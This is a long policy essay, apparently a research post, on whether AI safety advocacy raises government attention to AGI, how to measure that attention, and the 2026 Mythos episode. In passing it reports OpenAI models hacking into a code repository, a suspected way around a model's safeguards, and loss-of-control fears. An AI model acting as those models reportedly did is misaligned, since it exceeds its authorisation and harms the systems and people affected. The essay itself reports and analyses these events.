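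Advocacy's past influence is probably a better guide to its present influence in countries without frontier labs. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a large majority of the people who organize AI summits or work at bodies such as the UN and the OECD have never discussed the risks from AGI. As far as its author knows, CeSIA was the first organization to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. A briefing at such an institution may be the first an official hears of these risks.

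Lab narratives may even put some of these officials off. The essay cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who reported after the AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles see "AGI" as an American imperialist construct. They might listen to an advocate with no ties to American labs more readily than to OpenAI. Each briefing could then do more good or more harm than one in Washington, although a country without labs is also less able to join a race to build AGI.

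Past influence still matters for blame, which concerns what people did rather than what they should do next. Ngo argues that nobody should entrust great power to people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, or to communities that fail to hold such people accountable. He wants readers to consider this history when they decide whom to work for and whom to fund. The history may also affect how officials respond to further advocacy. A legislator who believes the safety movement helped to build the labs might discount its warnings or suspect it of promoting the labs, which would make further advocacy less effective.

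### Can advocates trust their own estimates?

Ngo also distrusts the kind of reasoning the formula requires. He argues that there are always many ways to imagine how things would have gone without you, so people tend to pick the ones that suit them. He expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. But the most likely rivals were also researchers who said they were working on safety, and they were using the same excuse. Ngo compares this to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell before it bursts. He recommends choosing as if you were deciding for many other people as well as yourself.

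Suppose five groups are each considering whether to lobby a government that has a 5% chance of paying serious attention. On the logistic curve, each calculates that its own push would add 2.3 percentage points, which comes to about 11 points for all five. Together they would add 23 points, because each push makes the next one more effective. If the chance were already 95%, they would overestimate their combined effect, since their separate estimates would add up to 8 points and the real total would be 4.3.

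An advocate should therefore count the whole campaign that a decision is likely to set off, including the groups that will copy the decision or reason the same way. This makes ΔR larger, but P still doesn't belong in the comparison, because even a fully coordinated movement couldn't undo the founding of DeepMind.

Self-serving estimates are harder to guard against. Advocates find it comfortable to believe that governments already know about AGI, much as lab staff found it comfortable to believe that someone else would build it. That is a good reason to base the estimate on evidence outsiders can check, such as what officials said before and after a briefing. Ngo doesn't conclude that advocates should keep quiet, and he is more excited about the movement for a pause than about the rest of the safety community.

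### If advocacy adds little attention, what good does it do?

Saturation is only partly good news for advocates. If officials will notice AGI anyway, drawing their attention to it with a warning can hardly start a race or produce restraint. An advocate who dismisses concerns about harm because officials would have noticed anyway can't consistently tell donors that every briefing matters.

Further advocacy could still matter if it changes what governments conclude about AGI, even if it no longer changes whether they pay attention to it. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects AI to become far more prominent in politics once human-level systems are widely deployed. He advises people to shape political conditions before then rather than fight over policy straight away.

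Government attention that comes without advocacy does not necessarily lead to restraint. According to *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, early accidents or near misses would make it easier to pass some regulation but also encourage governments to invest heavily in AI. The author, who has since revised some of these views, thinks that governments see AI as a powerful gun that also produces money. They can see why bad actors shouldn't have it, but somebody has to explain Karnofsky's point that AI could turn on its owners.

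Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments with its hacking ability. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* grants that Mythos may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil society groups combined. But in the author's meetings with ministers' staff, officials took in the cyber risk without becoming concerned about other AI risks. The European Union pushed hard for sovereignty, and safety seemed to become a lower priority. This is one advocate's impression, but it suggests that a capability event can get officials' attention without making them worry about losing control of AI.

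A rough calculation shows how much their conclusions can matter. Score a government that races as −100, one that shows restraint as +100, and one that pays no attention as 0. Suppose that a government that pays attention has a 40% chance of choosing restraint and otherwise races. Advocacy raises this chance to 41% and adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the government pays attention. If the chance of attention was initially 50%, the expected score falls from −10 to −10.8, because most of the extra attention leads to racing. If it was 95%, the score rises from −19 to −17.4. Whether the campaign helps therefore depends on how likely the government already was to pay attention. If governments that pay attention were more likely to choose restraint than racing, extra attention would help in both cases.

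Grace uses a simple game to show why a belief about danger could change a government's choice. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If there is no danger, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, at a cost of ten units to each player. Now the best choice is to copy the other player, so if both expect restraint, neither builds. With her payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. The numbers are made up, as she says, but two governments could pay equal attention to AGI and still choose differently because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

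More attention might also pay for more safety research. One reader in the discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* estimates that the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, and argues that governments could multiply the smaller sum many times over but not the larger one. This comparison shows how much safety spending could grow, but not which kind of research a newly interested government would fund.

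Advocates can also push a government toward the wrong conclusions. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes a campaign group's web page claiming that bad actors would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. The author thought that cybersecurity experts would reject this scenario, and that the page might encourage people to invest in AI for cyberattacks. The group made some changes after the author complained. Saturation doesn't protect against such a message, because the officials who already follow AI closely are best placed to act on it.

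## Choosing what to measure as government attention

In the formula, state attention is a single quantity, A, but nobody publishes a figure for it. Anyone estimating how much attention advocacy adds must first decide what counts as more attention, and that choice can change the estimate.

A June 2025 House hearing on AI and competition with China shows the difficulty of choosing a measure. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI, possibly the United States, could give rise to an independent superintelligence. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* presents such remarks as signs of a change in Congress. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the same hearing, also welcomes the growing awareness, but describes most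 of the talk as rhetoric about whether America would "win", which often meant market share. Counting the members who mentioned AGI makes the hearing look like a turning point, while measuring the time spent on each topic would make it look more like a routine session on beating China.

### Four possible measures

Mentions in speech are the easiest thing to count. Anyone can search transcripts for "AGI", "superintelligence" or "loss of control" and repeat the search a year later. But a search misses officials who describe the idea in other words, and it includes those who mention it only to dismiss it. The count also depends heavily on how the concern is defined. CeSIA collected 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About 7% raised concerns about losing control of AI, but only around ten, less than 1%, described a threat to humanity's existence. Those submissions came from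 organizations rather than officials, but a search of parliamentary records would have the same problem.

Stated belief that AGI is near comes closer to what matters, because a minister who expects AGI in fifty years has little reason to race for it or restrain it now. But officials rarely give dates, and what they say in public may not be what they think. At a House roundtable in April 2026, according to an article on Rep. Min's official website, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A search for mentions of catastrophe should count his question, but it is harder to say whether the question expresses a belief.

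The third option is to sort officials by whether they use race framing or restraint framing, but the word "race" doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the June hearing that the United States was in two races. One is with China for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. He described the other, toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time and our own creation". A program that searched for "race" would count both as race framing, although he meant the second as a warning. At the 2026 roundtable, Beall also warned that Congress risked losing the country's competitive edge if it neglected national security concerns, so a single statement may not be enough to classify a speaker.

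Some speeches contain both frames. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript (2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He called that army a form of AGI, then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". An analyst coding such a speech should separately record what the speaker thinks the danger is (the AI, a rival country or both) and what the speaker wants the government to do about it.

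An official can accept that AGI is dangerous and still want to build it first. Axios (2025) asked members of the commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI about losing control of the technology. One member, Kuiken, agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way" but said he would still "rather have the United States government with this capability" than leave it to China.

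Commitments of money, institutions or law are the most convincing evidence of government attention, because governments give something up to make them and they are hard to reverse. They are also rare, take a long time to make, and have many causes. A government might pay for data centres to create jobs, so the spending counts as attention to AGI only if the officials who approved it gave AGI as a reason.

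Two bills from 2026 are strong evidence of restraint framing among their sponsors, but neither was a commitment by the United States when its sponsors presented it. In July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. They introduced it after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into a major repository of computer code, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

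### Why different officials need different measures

Backbench legislators, who hold no office in the government, speak often but control little. Ministers control budgets and can set up institutions, but usually keep to an agreed line in public. Security agencies can run large programmes while saying almost nothing about them. If thirty more legislators called for limits on AGI while a defence ministry quietly began to build it, a single score combining attention from all these groups might show the country moving toward restraint.

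These groups also seem to differ in how aware they are of AGI. The head of CeSIA guesses that at least a third of the policymakers they have met at international forums haven't reached even the lowest step on a scale of AGI awareness, and thinks national legislatures are a bit further along.

Being in government may also affect how politicians frame AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) compared what politicians in 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Members of governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, while opposition members leaned more toward threats and regulation. The difference remained after adjusting for party family, country and year, though the paper doesn't claim that taking office caused it. If the same pattern holds for AGI, counting all legislators will make a government look more cautious than it is.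 A government can also change course on AI without its legislature, as the White House did in 2026.

| Audience | What it controls | Most useful measures | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbench legislators | Questions, bills and votes | Mentions, stated belief and framing, member by member | Private views |
| Ministers and their staff | Budgets, institutions and the government's programme | Commitments, with the reasons ministers gave for them | Plans that have not reached a budget |
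| Security agencies | Intelligence, procurement and secret research | Published budgets, contracts, recruitment and threat assessments | Anything classified |

### A survey of Congress by language models

In January 2026, a LessWrong user called zroe1 published results from a project that tried to measure belief and framing across all of Congress. zroe1 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on AI, then had GPT-4o score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member never brought up China when discussing AI, and 100 meant that China was their only reason for caring about AI.

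The author judged that roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4%, took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from another 151, more than a quarter. Some of them may have had nothing to say, but the search may also have missed quotes, so the lack of quotes is not evidence that these members doubt AGI.

The author acknowledges that the results are noisy because summarizing people's beliefs is subjective, politicians change their minds, and an AI system wrote much of the code, which was not carefully checked. The author cross-checked the quotes used in the write-up and found that the model had invented few of them, but only spot-checked the scores. The scores for existential risk looked mostly random when plotted against ideology, except that a majority of the most worried members were Democrats.

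The write-up lists 21 members by name, with a short verdict on each. Going through the list again and sorting it by framing gives the following:

| Main concern | Members | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Beating China | 7 | 6 Republicans, 1 Democrat |
| Safety, including loss of control | 11 | 8 Democrats, 2 Republicans, 1 independent |
| Mixed or unclear | 3 | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat |

So a third of the legislators who took AGI seriously spoke mainly about beating China. This supports the worry that people can believe AGI will be powerful without accepting the case for restraint. Still, 11 of the 18 members with a clear main concern, or about 61%, leaned toward safety, which is more encouraging than the earlier example, where a government that paid attention had a 40% chance of choosing restraint. But Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and they made up nearly all of the group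 that talked about beating China.

These proportions depend on how strictly one reads the verdicts. The author says five of the seven were concerned only about losing to China and the other two were mostly concerned about that. Moran, whom I counted under safety in the table, also focuses heavily on China, and so did Krishnamoorthi in his *Matrix* speech. Race framing could therefore describe 5 to 9 of the 21.

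Some members may not belong on the list. In the quote given for him, Eric Burlison calls AI potentially "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which someone could believe without expecting AGI. The only evidence given for Dan Crenshaw is that he recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023.

The list also doesn't show what further advocacy would do. The survey doesn't record how members formed their views, so we can't assume from it that a third of newly persuaded legislators would want to race. The seven may have heard about AGI from labs, defence officials or one another. Advocates need to know how the next legislators they reach will respond, and those legislators may differ from the ones who took an interest early.

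### Why two counts do not make a trend

The January survey gives a figure of about 20, and the CeSIA essay counts 40 members by mid-2026. Together they look like a doubling in half a year, which fits the growth rate given with the later count, a doubling roughly every five and a half months.

But the counts measure different things. The survey used each member's statements as a whole to assess whether the member took AGI seriously. The later count includes any member who has discussed AGI or loss of control, so it can include a sceptic, or someone who worries about rogue AI without expecting AGI soon. It is also cumulative, so it can fall only when members leave. Under the later definition, the January count might already have been well above 20.

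The stated growth rate doesn't fit the longer record either. The count reportedly began at a handful in early 2023. If that means five members, reaching 40 took three doublings in about 41 months, or one every 14 months. Doubling every five and a half months would have produced a count above 800, which is more than the 535 members of Congress. Perhaps the faster rate describes only a recent period. The count seems to come from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, which has an interest in showing that its cause is gaining ground.

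To measure a trend, someone would have to apply one definition to dated statements from both periods, using the same search method and scoring model. This should be feasible, since the survey's code is public and a full run reportedly costs about $300. It would also be worth doing soon, because the count of 40 is probably already too low. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that by September 2026 legislators in both parties were proposing new rules because they feared that developers were losing control of their models. Rozen, writing for Reuters that month, describes a letter from Senator Josh Hawley asking OpenAI about the July hacking incident, and similar requests from several other lawmakers.

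### How to build a larger record

The study of 33 parliaments shows how researchers could do this on a much larger scale. Chueri and Törnberg wrote a separate program for each country to collect official records from January 2023 to April 2026, and removed procedural remarks. This left 1,514,950 speeches, each with its date, speaker and party where possible. They then searched the speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages. They kept the search broad because later steps could remove irrelevant speeches but couldn't recover missed ones.

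The search produced 19,411 candidates. A language model read each one and kept the 5,317 that connected AI with work. Without being told the speaker's party, it also recorded whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response they favoured. The researchers compared its decisions with 728 human judgements. On the main set of 538 speeches, the model agreed with the lead coder about relevance 97.8% of the time. On 190 speeches that the researchers chose for their difficulty, agreement with a second coder fell to 85.8%.

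The results are about jobs rather than AGI, so they can't measure the attention hazard, but they give a sense of scale. AI appeared in only 1.70% of speeches in early 2026, up from 1.06% in 2023, and AGI must be rarer still. Chueri and Törnberg also caution that speech does not directly measure policy, which depends on coalition bargaining, bureaucracies, courts and many other factors.

An AGI version would need different sources too. The corpus covers full debates in lower houses, or in the single chamber of parliaments that have only one. It leaves out the US Senate, including Sanders, Hawley and five others on the survey's list of 21, and committee hearings, where much of the detailed discussion takes place, such as the one in June 2025.

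Rare subjects are difficult for automatic classifiers. Suppose 1% of the 19,411 candidate speeches, or about 194, were about AGI. A model that wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would add about 384 false alarms, about twice the number of real cases. Someone would have to read every flagged speech before reporting a trend.

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, ran into a similar problem while sorting more than 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments by policy topic. They paid about $100 for GPT-4o to label 34,800 speeches, then used these to train a smaller model that could label the rest cheaply. GPT-4o agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. But the sample contained only 145 speeches about public lands, and the smaller model was bad at recognizing them. Its F1 score for that topic, which combines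 the share of real cases it found with the share of its finds that were real, was 0.30 out of 1. The team searched for phrases such as "national park" and "forest fire", added 779 more examples, and raised the score to 0.80. Researchers studying attention to AGI could do the same with phrases about AGI, though most parliaments may have few examples to find.

### The valley between ignorance and understanding

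The discussion so far has treated more attention as movement along a single scale. A co-author of *The Manhattan Trap* has suggested in an online essay that the middle of that scale, which the essay calls a "valley of doom", may be the most dangerous part.

A government that has barely thought about AGI may still slow AI down because voters worry about jobs, deepfakes or their children's safety. A few officials who fear extinction may also achieve something modest. The essay cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up partly because of such fears.

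As officials learn more about AGI, they realize that it could give its owner a decisive advantage over other countries. They then see China, rather than the AI, as the main threat, and national security overrides the concerns that might have slowed development. Only a government that understands the danger more fully sees that an uncontrolled AI would threaten its own country no matter who built it. Strong measures, such as a treaty with China, then become possible.

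Some historical evidence supports the middle of this story. The essay cites the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed because of national rivalry, even though governments understood how dangerous nuclear weapons were. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that security officials can sometimes see restraint as in their country's interest.

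The hypothesis matters because it would make the effect of advocacy depend on how far it raises awareness. Using the earlier scores of −100 for racing and +100 for restraint, suppose that as a government's awareness grows from low to moderate to high, its chance of paying serious attention rises from 20% to 60% to 95%, and its chance of choosing restraint, if it pays attention, goes from 50% to 30% to 70%. Its expected score would then go from 0 to −24 to +38. A campaign that stalled at moderate awareness would have done harm, though a later campaign that raised awareness from moderate to high would do a great deal of good. These numbers are invented, and a different set could produce no valley.

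Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of awareness that doesn't include how a government frames AGI. The essay itself calls "awake" a confused concept, since it combines knowing about superintelligence, giving it priority, understanding the military advantage and seeing an existential threat. If "fully awake" also means seeing the AI as the threat, fully awake governments will favour restraint by definition, and any government that races could be dismissed as not awake enough. The commissioners who acknowledged the risks of AGI but still wanted to build it would not count against the hypothesis, however much they knew.

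The January survey could provide a first, crude test, because it scored members separately on AGI, existential risk and China. If there is a valley, the focus on China should be strongest among members with middling AGI scores and weaker among those with low or high scores. The published charts compare each score with ideology, but the underlying data are public. A valley in those data could still be misleading. For example, it might reflect party rather than awareness, because conservative members are more likely to focus only on China.

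Researchers would do better to follow the same officials over time, scoring their knowledge and framing before and after an event such as the OpenAI hacking incident to see whether those who learned the most moved toward racing or restraint. The bills and letters that followed the incident suggest that some legislators moved toward restraint, but officials who came to favor racing might have had less reason to say so publicly. To find out what governments did, researchers would also have to compare their commitments. Only a few countries could plausibly race to build AGI, so there would be very few cases to compare.

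## Estimating what governments would notice without further advocacy

Baseline attention is the attention governments would pay to AGI without further advocacy. Nobody can observe it directly, because advocates have been active the whole time. The best substitute is to study moments when people suddenly paid far more attention to AI, and ask how much of the change would have happened without advocacy.

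OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the better measured of two such moments, but it is older, and the measurements come from the news rather than from governments. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led to government decisions, but nobody has measured its effects systematically.

### How much news ChatGPT made

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). Removing duplicates and articles that did not discuss AI left 5,846. The sites published an average of 132 of these a month before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 842 a month after it.

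That is a rise of about 6.4 times, but the paper's abstract says media attention rose "tenfold", and the body doesn't explain the larger number. Six months at each of the two averages would give 5,844 articles, almost exactly the total, so 6.4 is the figure to use. The abstract's figure may have come from the Indian sites, where coverage did grow about tenfold.

Even 6.4 may be somewhat high. The team found the articles through Google and saw signs that it favours recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which might be due to the search engine as much as to Fox's coverage. But Google search data also show a surge at the same time, so the jump itself is surely real.

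Coverage of AGI seems to have grown in proportion to the rest. AGI appeared in 15 articles before the release and 100 after it, or about 1.9% of the total in both periods. With only 15 articles in the first period, though, the true share then could have been anywhere from about 1% to 3%, so it may in fact have risen or fallen.

The tone changed more clearly. Words such as "warn" became three times as common in sentences about AI, relative to other language. Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from each period. One judged that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64%, and the other judged that it rose from 31% to 67.5%. Mentions of vague threats roughly doubled, but much of the overall increase concerned particular uses of AI, such as fraud. Newspapers could report on such uses, including students cheating with ChatGPT,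 without the safety movement's help.

### Separating the models from the letters

Advocates were also active in those six months. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) observes that much of the media's attention turned to long-term risks and human extinction after the pause letter. The average of 842 articles a month therefore mixes the effects of two models and two public warnings.

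Coverage began to climb around the end of November, almost four months before the pause letter, so the letter can't have started the rise. The extinction statement appeared the day before the study's window closed, so it can have added very little to a six-month average. The pause letter could have affected coverage during the last 71 days of the window, but its effect is hard to isolate because it came eight days after GPT-4. Comparing one six-month average with another can't show whether the articles from those ten weeks were due to the letter, the new model or ChatGPT's continuing spread. Ryazanov and colleagues think the overall increase was almost certainly due to ChatGPT, but they say their method can't establish causes.

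An interrupted time series would do better. Researchers using this method estimate the trend before an event, then check whether the numbers depart from it afterwards. With several events, the model might look like this:

log(nₜ) = a + bt + c₁·ChatGPTₜ + c₂·GPT4ₜ + c₃·Letterₜ + c₄·Statementₜ + errorₜ

Here nₜ is the number of articles published on day t, and a and b describe the existing trend. Each named event is a variable that changes from 0 to 1 on the event's date. The coefficient c₃ measures how much coverage jumped after the pause letter, beyond what the trend and the other events account for.

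To estimate the letter's effect, researchers would need daily article counts, because monthly counts would put GPT-4 and the letter in the same month. They would need several years of data from before ChatGPT, since coverage of AI was already at a historic high, and many months of data from after the extinction statement. They would also have to collect old and new articles in the same way and use a model in which each effect fades over time. Even then, GPT-4 and the letter were only eight days apart, so the model might not separate a slow response to GPT-4 from a quick response to the letter. A comparison group would help, such as news sites that covered GPT-4 heavily but ignored the letter. A simpler check would be to count how many articles from the ten weeks between the letter and the extinction statement mention the letter.

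Another difficulty, which better data wouldn't remove, is that the letter was partly a response to GPT-4. The same letter would probably have attracted much less notice in 2021. If the letter needed GPT-4 to make news, and GPT-4 made more news because of the letter, then some of the coverage depended on both and would disappear if either were missing. That coverage counts as part of what the letter added, so the baseline includes only the coverage GPT-4 would have received without the letter.

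Swedish opinion pieces give a small hint about how far the pause letter set the agenda. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading newspapers up to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Academics alone wrote 31 of them, and politicians wrote 14. The letter should have had an advantage in Sweden because Max Tegmark, the physicist who initiated it, is a familiar expert in the media there. But writers put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, and the letter's warning about the distant future apparently didn't stop that shift, though 74 articles are too few to settle much.

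News coverage is also only a proxy for government attention. Bruinsma and colleagues cite British research which found that the national media tended to lead the conversation and that politicians and editors influenced each other. Coverage is therefore a reasonable early sign of what ministers will have to respond to, but not of what they will do.

### Mythos and the White House

In early 2026 the Trump administration feuded with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February Trump wrote that his administration "will not do business with them again!" Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which no government had done to an American company before. A federal judge blocked Trump's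 ban in March (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos. It said the model could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it would let only selected organizations use it. Government agencies soon wanted access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an administration official as saying that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools. The Department of Energy, for example, was worried about Chinese attacks on the electric grid. On 17 April the White House confirmed that its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to meet Amodei.

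Officials then began to discuss controls. Trump had scrapped President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but about fifteen months later his staff were considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* also reports that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

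TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Trump dropped the vetting order at the last minute on 21 May, after his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him about the industry's concerns. On 2 June, Trump issued an order after all, asking companies to voluntarily submit models for testing 30 days before release. Lobbyists had reportedly got the period cut from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

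The government soon went much further than a voluntary test when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff, and in response the company shut off both models for everyone. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the directive by raising concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the risk was no greater than with models already on sale.

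The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. It lifted the directive on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide. In the meantime, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks objected that the government was abandoning its strategy for winning the AI race, and warned in a post, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

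These were commitments rather than speeches, so they are strong evidence of state attention. But the officials were mostly worried about hacking and who had access to the models, rather than AI escaping control. The order on testing fits restraint framing, while the ban on foreigners looks more like an attempt to keep a strategic asset at home. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly also helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Many agencies that heard a model was dangerous responded by asking for it. This is roughly what someone worried about an attention hazard would predict, although the model's usefulness for defence gave the agencies an innocent reason to ask.

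### How much attention was left to gain

By September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were warning about AI and calling for slower development. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and grouped them with climate change and the Russia investigation. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) suggests that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him credit for it.

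Trump's staff did not all agree. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been encouraging some oversight behind the scenes, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). Republicans in Congress were divided too. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium and wanted Trump to hold a summit with congressional leaders and the labs.

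In early October, US officials were meeting almost daily about AI, and the government had a new "super intelligence" task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to do its work. The White House would have learned almost nothing new from another briefing on how powerful AI might become. But the president denied that AI could take over, and his advisers disagreed about how far to restrain it. The government could therefore hardly have paid more attention to AI as a prize, but it could have paid more attention to the danger.

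Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's latest warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so the government could catch up. He was running in a swing state two months before an election, so he may have been responding to voters as much as to Amodei. In a September poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also cites polling in which 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Politicians will now hear about the danger from pollsters even if advocates stop talking, though advocates may have helped shape those opinions.

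Even when a government could pay more attention to AGI, advocates may have no way to make it do so. Trump had heard the warnings and decided that his enemies were behind them. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Hearing the same message again from the same people might only confirm such suspicions.

Attention can also fall. Wiles had coordinated AI policy across the government for eight months, but she later stopped being chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes officials trying to make up for the staff upheavals. The S-shaped curve used earlier can't represent a fall, because on it attention stays where the last push left it. If attention depends on a few well-placed people, the baseline could drop when one of them leaves, and advocates might have to start again with the successor.

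### Two ways to count a lab's own warnings

The simplest way to count the Mythos episode is to attribute all of the attention to the model's abilities. Sacks's opinion is useful evidence for this view because he distrusts Anthropic. He asked whether the announcement was part of the company's "Chicken Little routine", but concluded that in this case the danger was "more on the real side", since a model that gets better at coding will also get better at finding bugs. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and called Mythos a "step up" from earlier models.

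Other labs were also close behind Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by the time the White House was considering its vetting order. In April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese developers would release downloadable models with the same abilities within about 18 months. If he was right, officials would have had to face the problem soon, whatever Anthropic said.

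The other way is to attribute part of the attention to advocacy. Anthropic's roots in the safety movement probably affected how it handled Mythos. The company tested the model for dangerous hacking abilities, withheld it from the public when it found them, and publicly explained why. A company less interested in safety might have sold Mythos as a coding assistant, and officials might have learned about its hacking abilities only after people had been attacked with it.

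Anthropic's critics also think the warnings made a difference. One administration official accused the company of using "fear tactics" to find sympathetic people in the government, and added, "They're succeeding." Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the June directive. LeCun has long opposed such warnings, which gave him a reason to blame them, and the reported trigger was Jassy's complaint, not Amodei's writing. However, Amodei had published an essay two days earlier that called for mandatory testing and presented Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the threat to national security. Some industry experts suspected that the warnings were marketing. If so, they would count as ordinary publicity by the labs, which doesn't depend on the safety movement.

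The UK institute's test belongs partly to each count. It was an independent check on Anthropic's claims, but the British government had set up the institute partly because of earlier fears about extinction. A government without such a body might have taken longer to decide whether to believe the company.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the chance that a government pays serious attention was 30% before Mythos, and that the episode added 1.2 to the log-odds, raising the chance to about 59%. Under the first way of counting, the whole increase comes from the model's abilities. Under the second, suppose 0.7 of the 1.2 comes from the model's abilities and 0.5 from Anthropic's handling of the model. Without that handling, the chance would have risen only to about 46%.

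So the two counts give estimates 12 or 13 percentage points apart for what a less cautious lab would have caused, but nearly the same estimate for the value of further advocacy. A new push of 0.4 would raise a 59% chance by about 9 points and a 46% chance by about 10.

An advocate deciding what to do next should count Anthropic's warnings as part of the baseline, since Amodei will presumably keep publishing essays whether or not a campaign group briefs another official. The baseline should exclude any part of a lab's caution that depends on continued outside pressure. If Anthropic tests and withholds its models partly because advocates would otherwise criticize it, less advocacy would eventually mean fewer warnings from the lab.

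The second count is more useful for predicting what governments will notice when the next dangerous model comes from somebody else. A lab that doesn't look for dangers, or doesn't report them, will give officials less to react to until something goes wrong. But accidents can alert officials too. No safety-minded company had to publicize the OpenAI hacking incident for it to lead to bills and letters in Congress, though OpenAI did have to admit what had happened.

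### Who gets to see ministers

Records of ministers' meetings can also help estimate the baseline, because they show who is already talking to them. British ministers have held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

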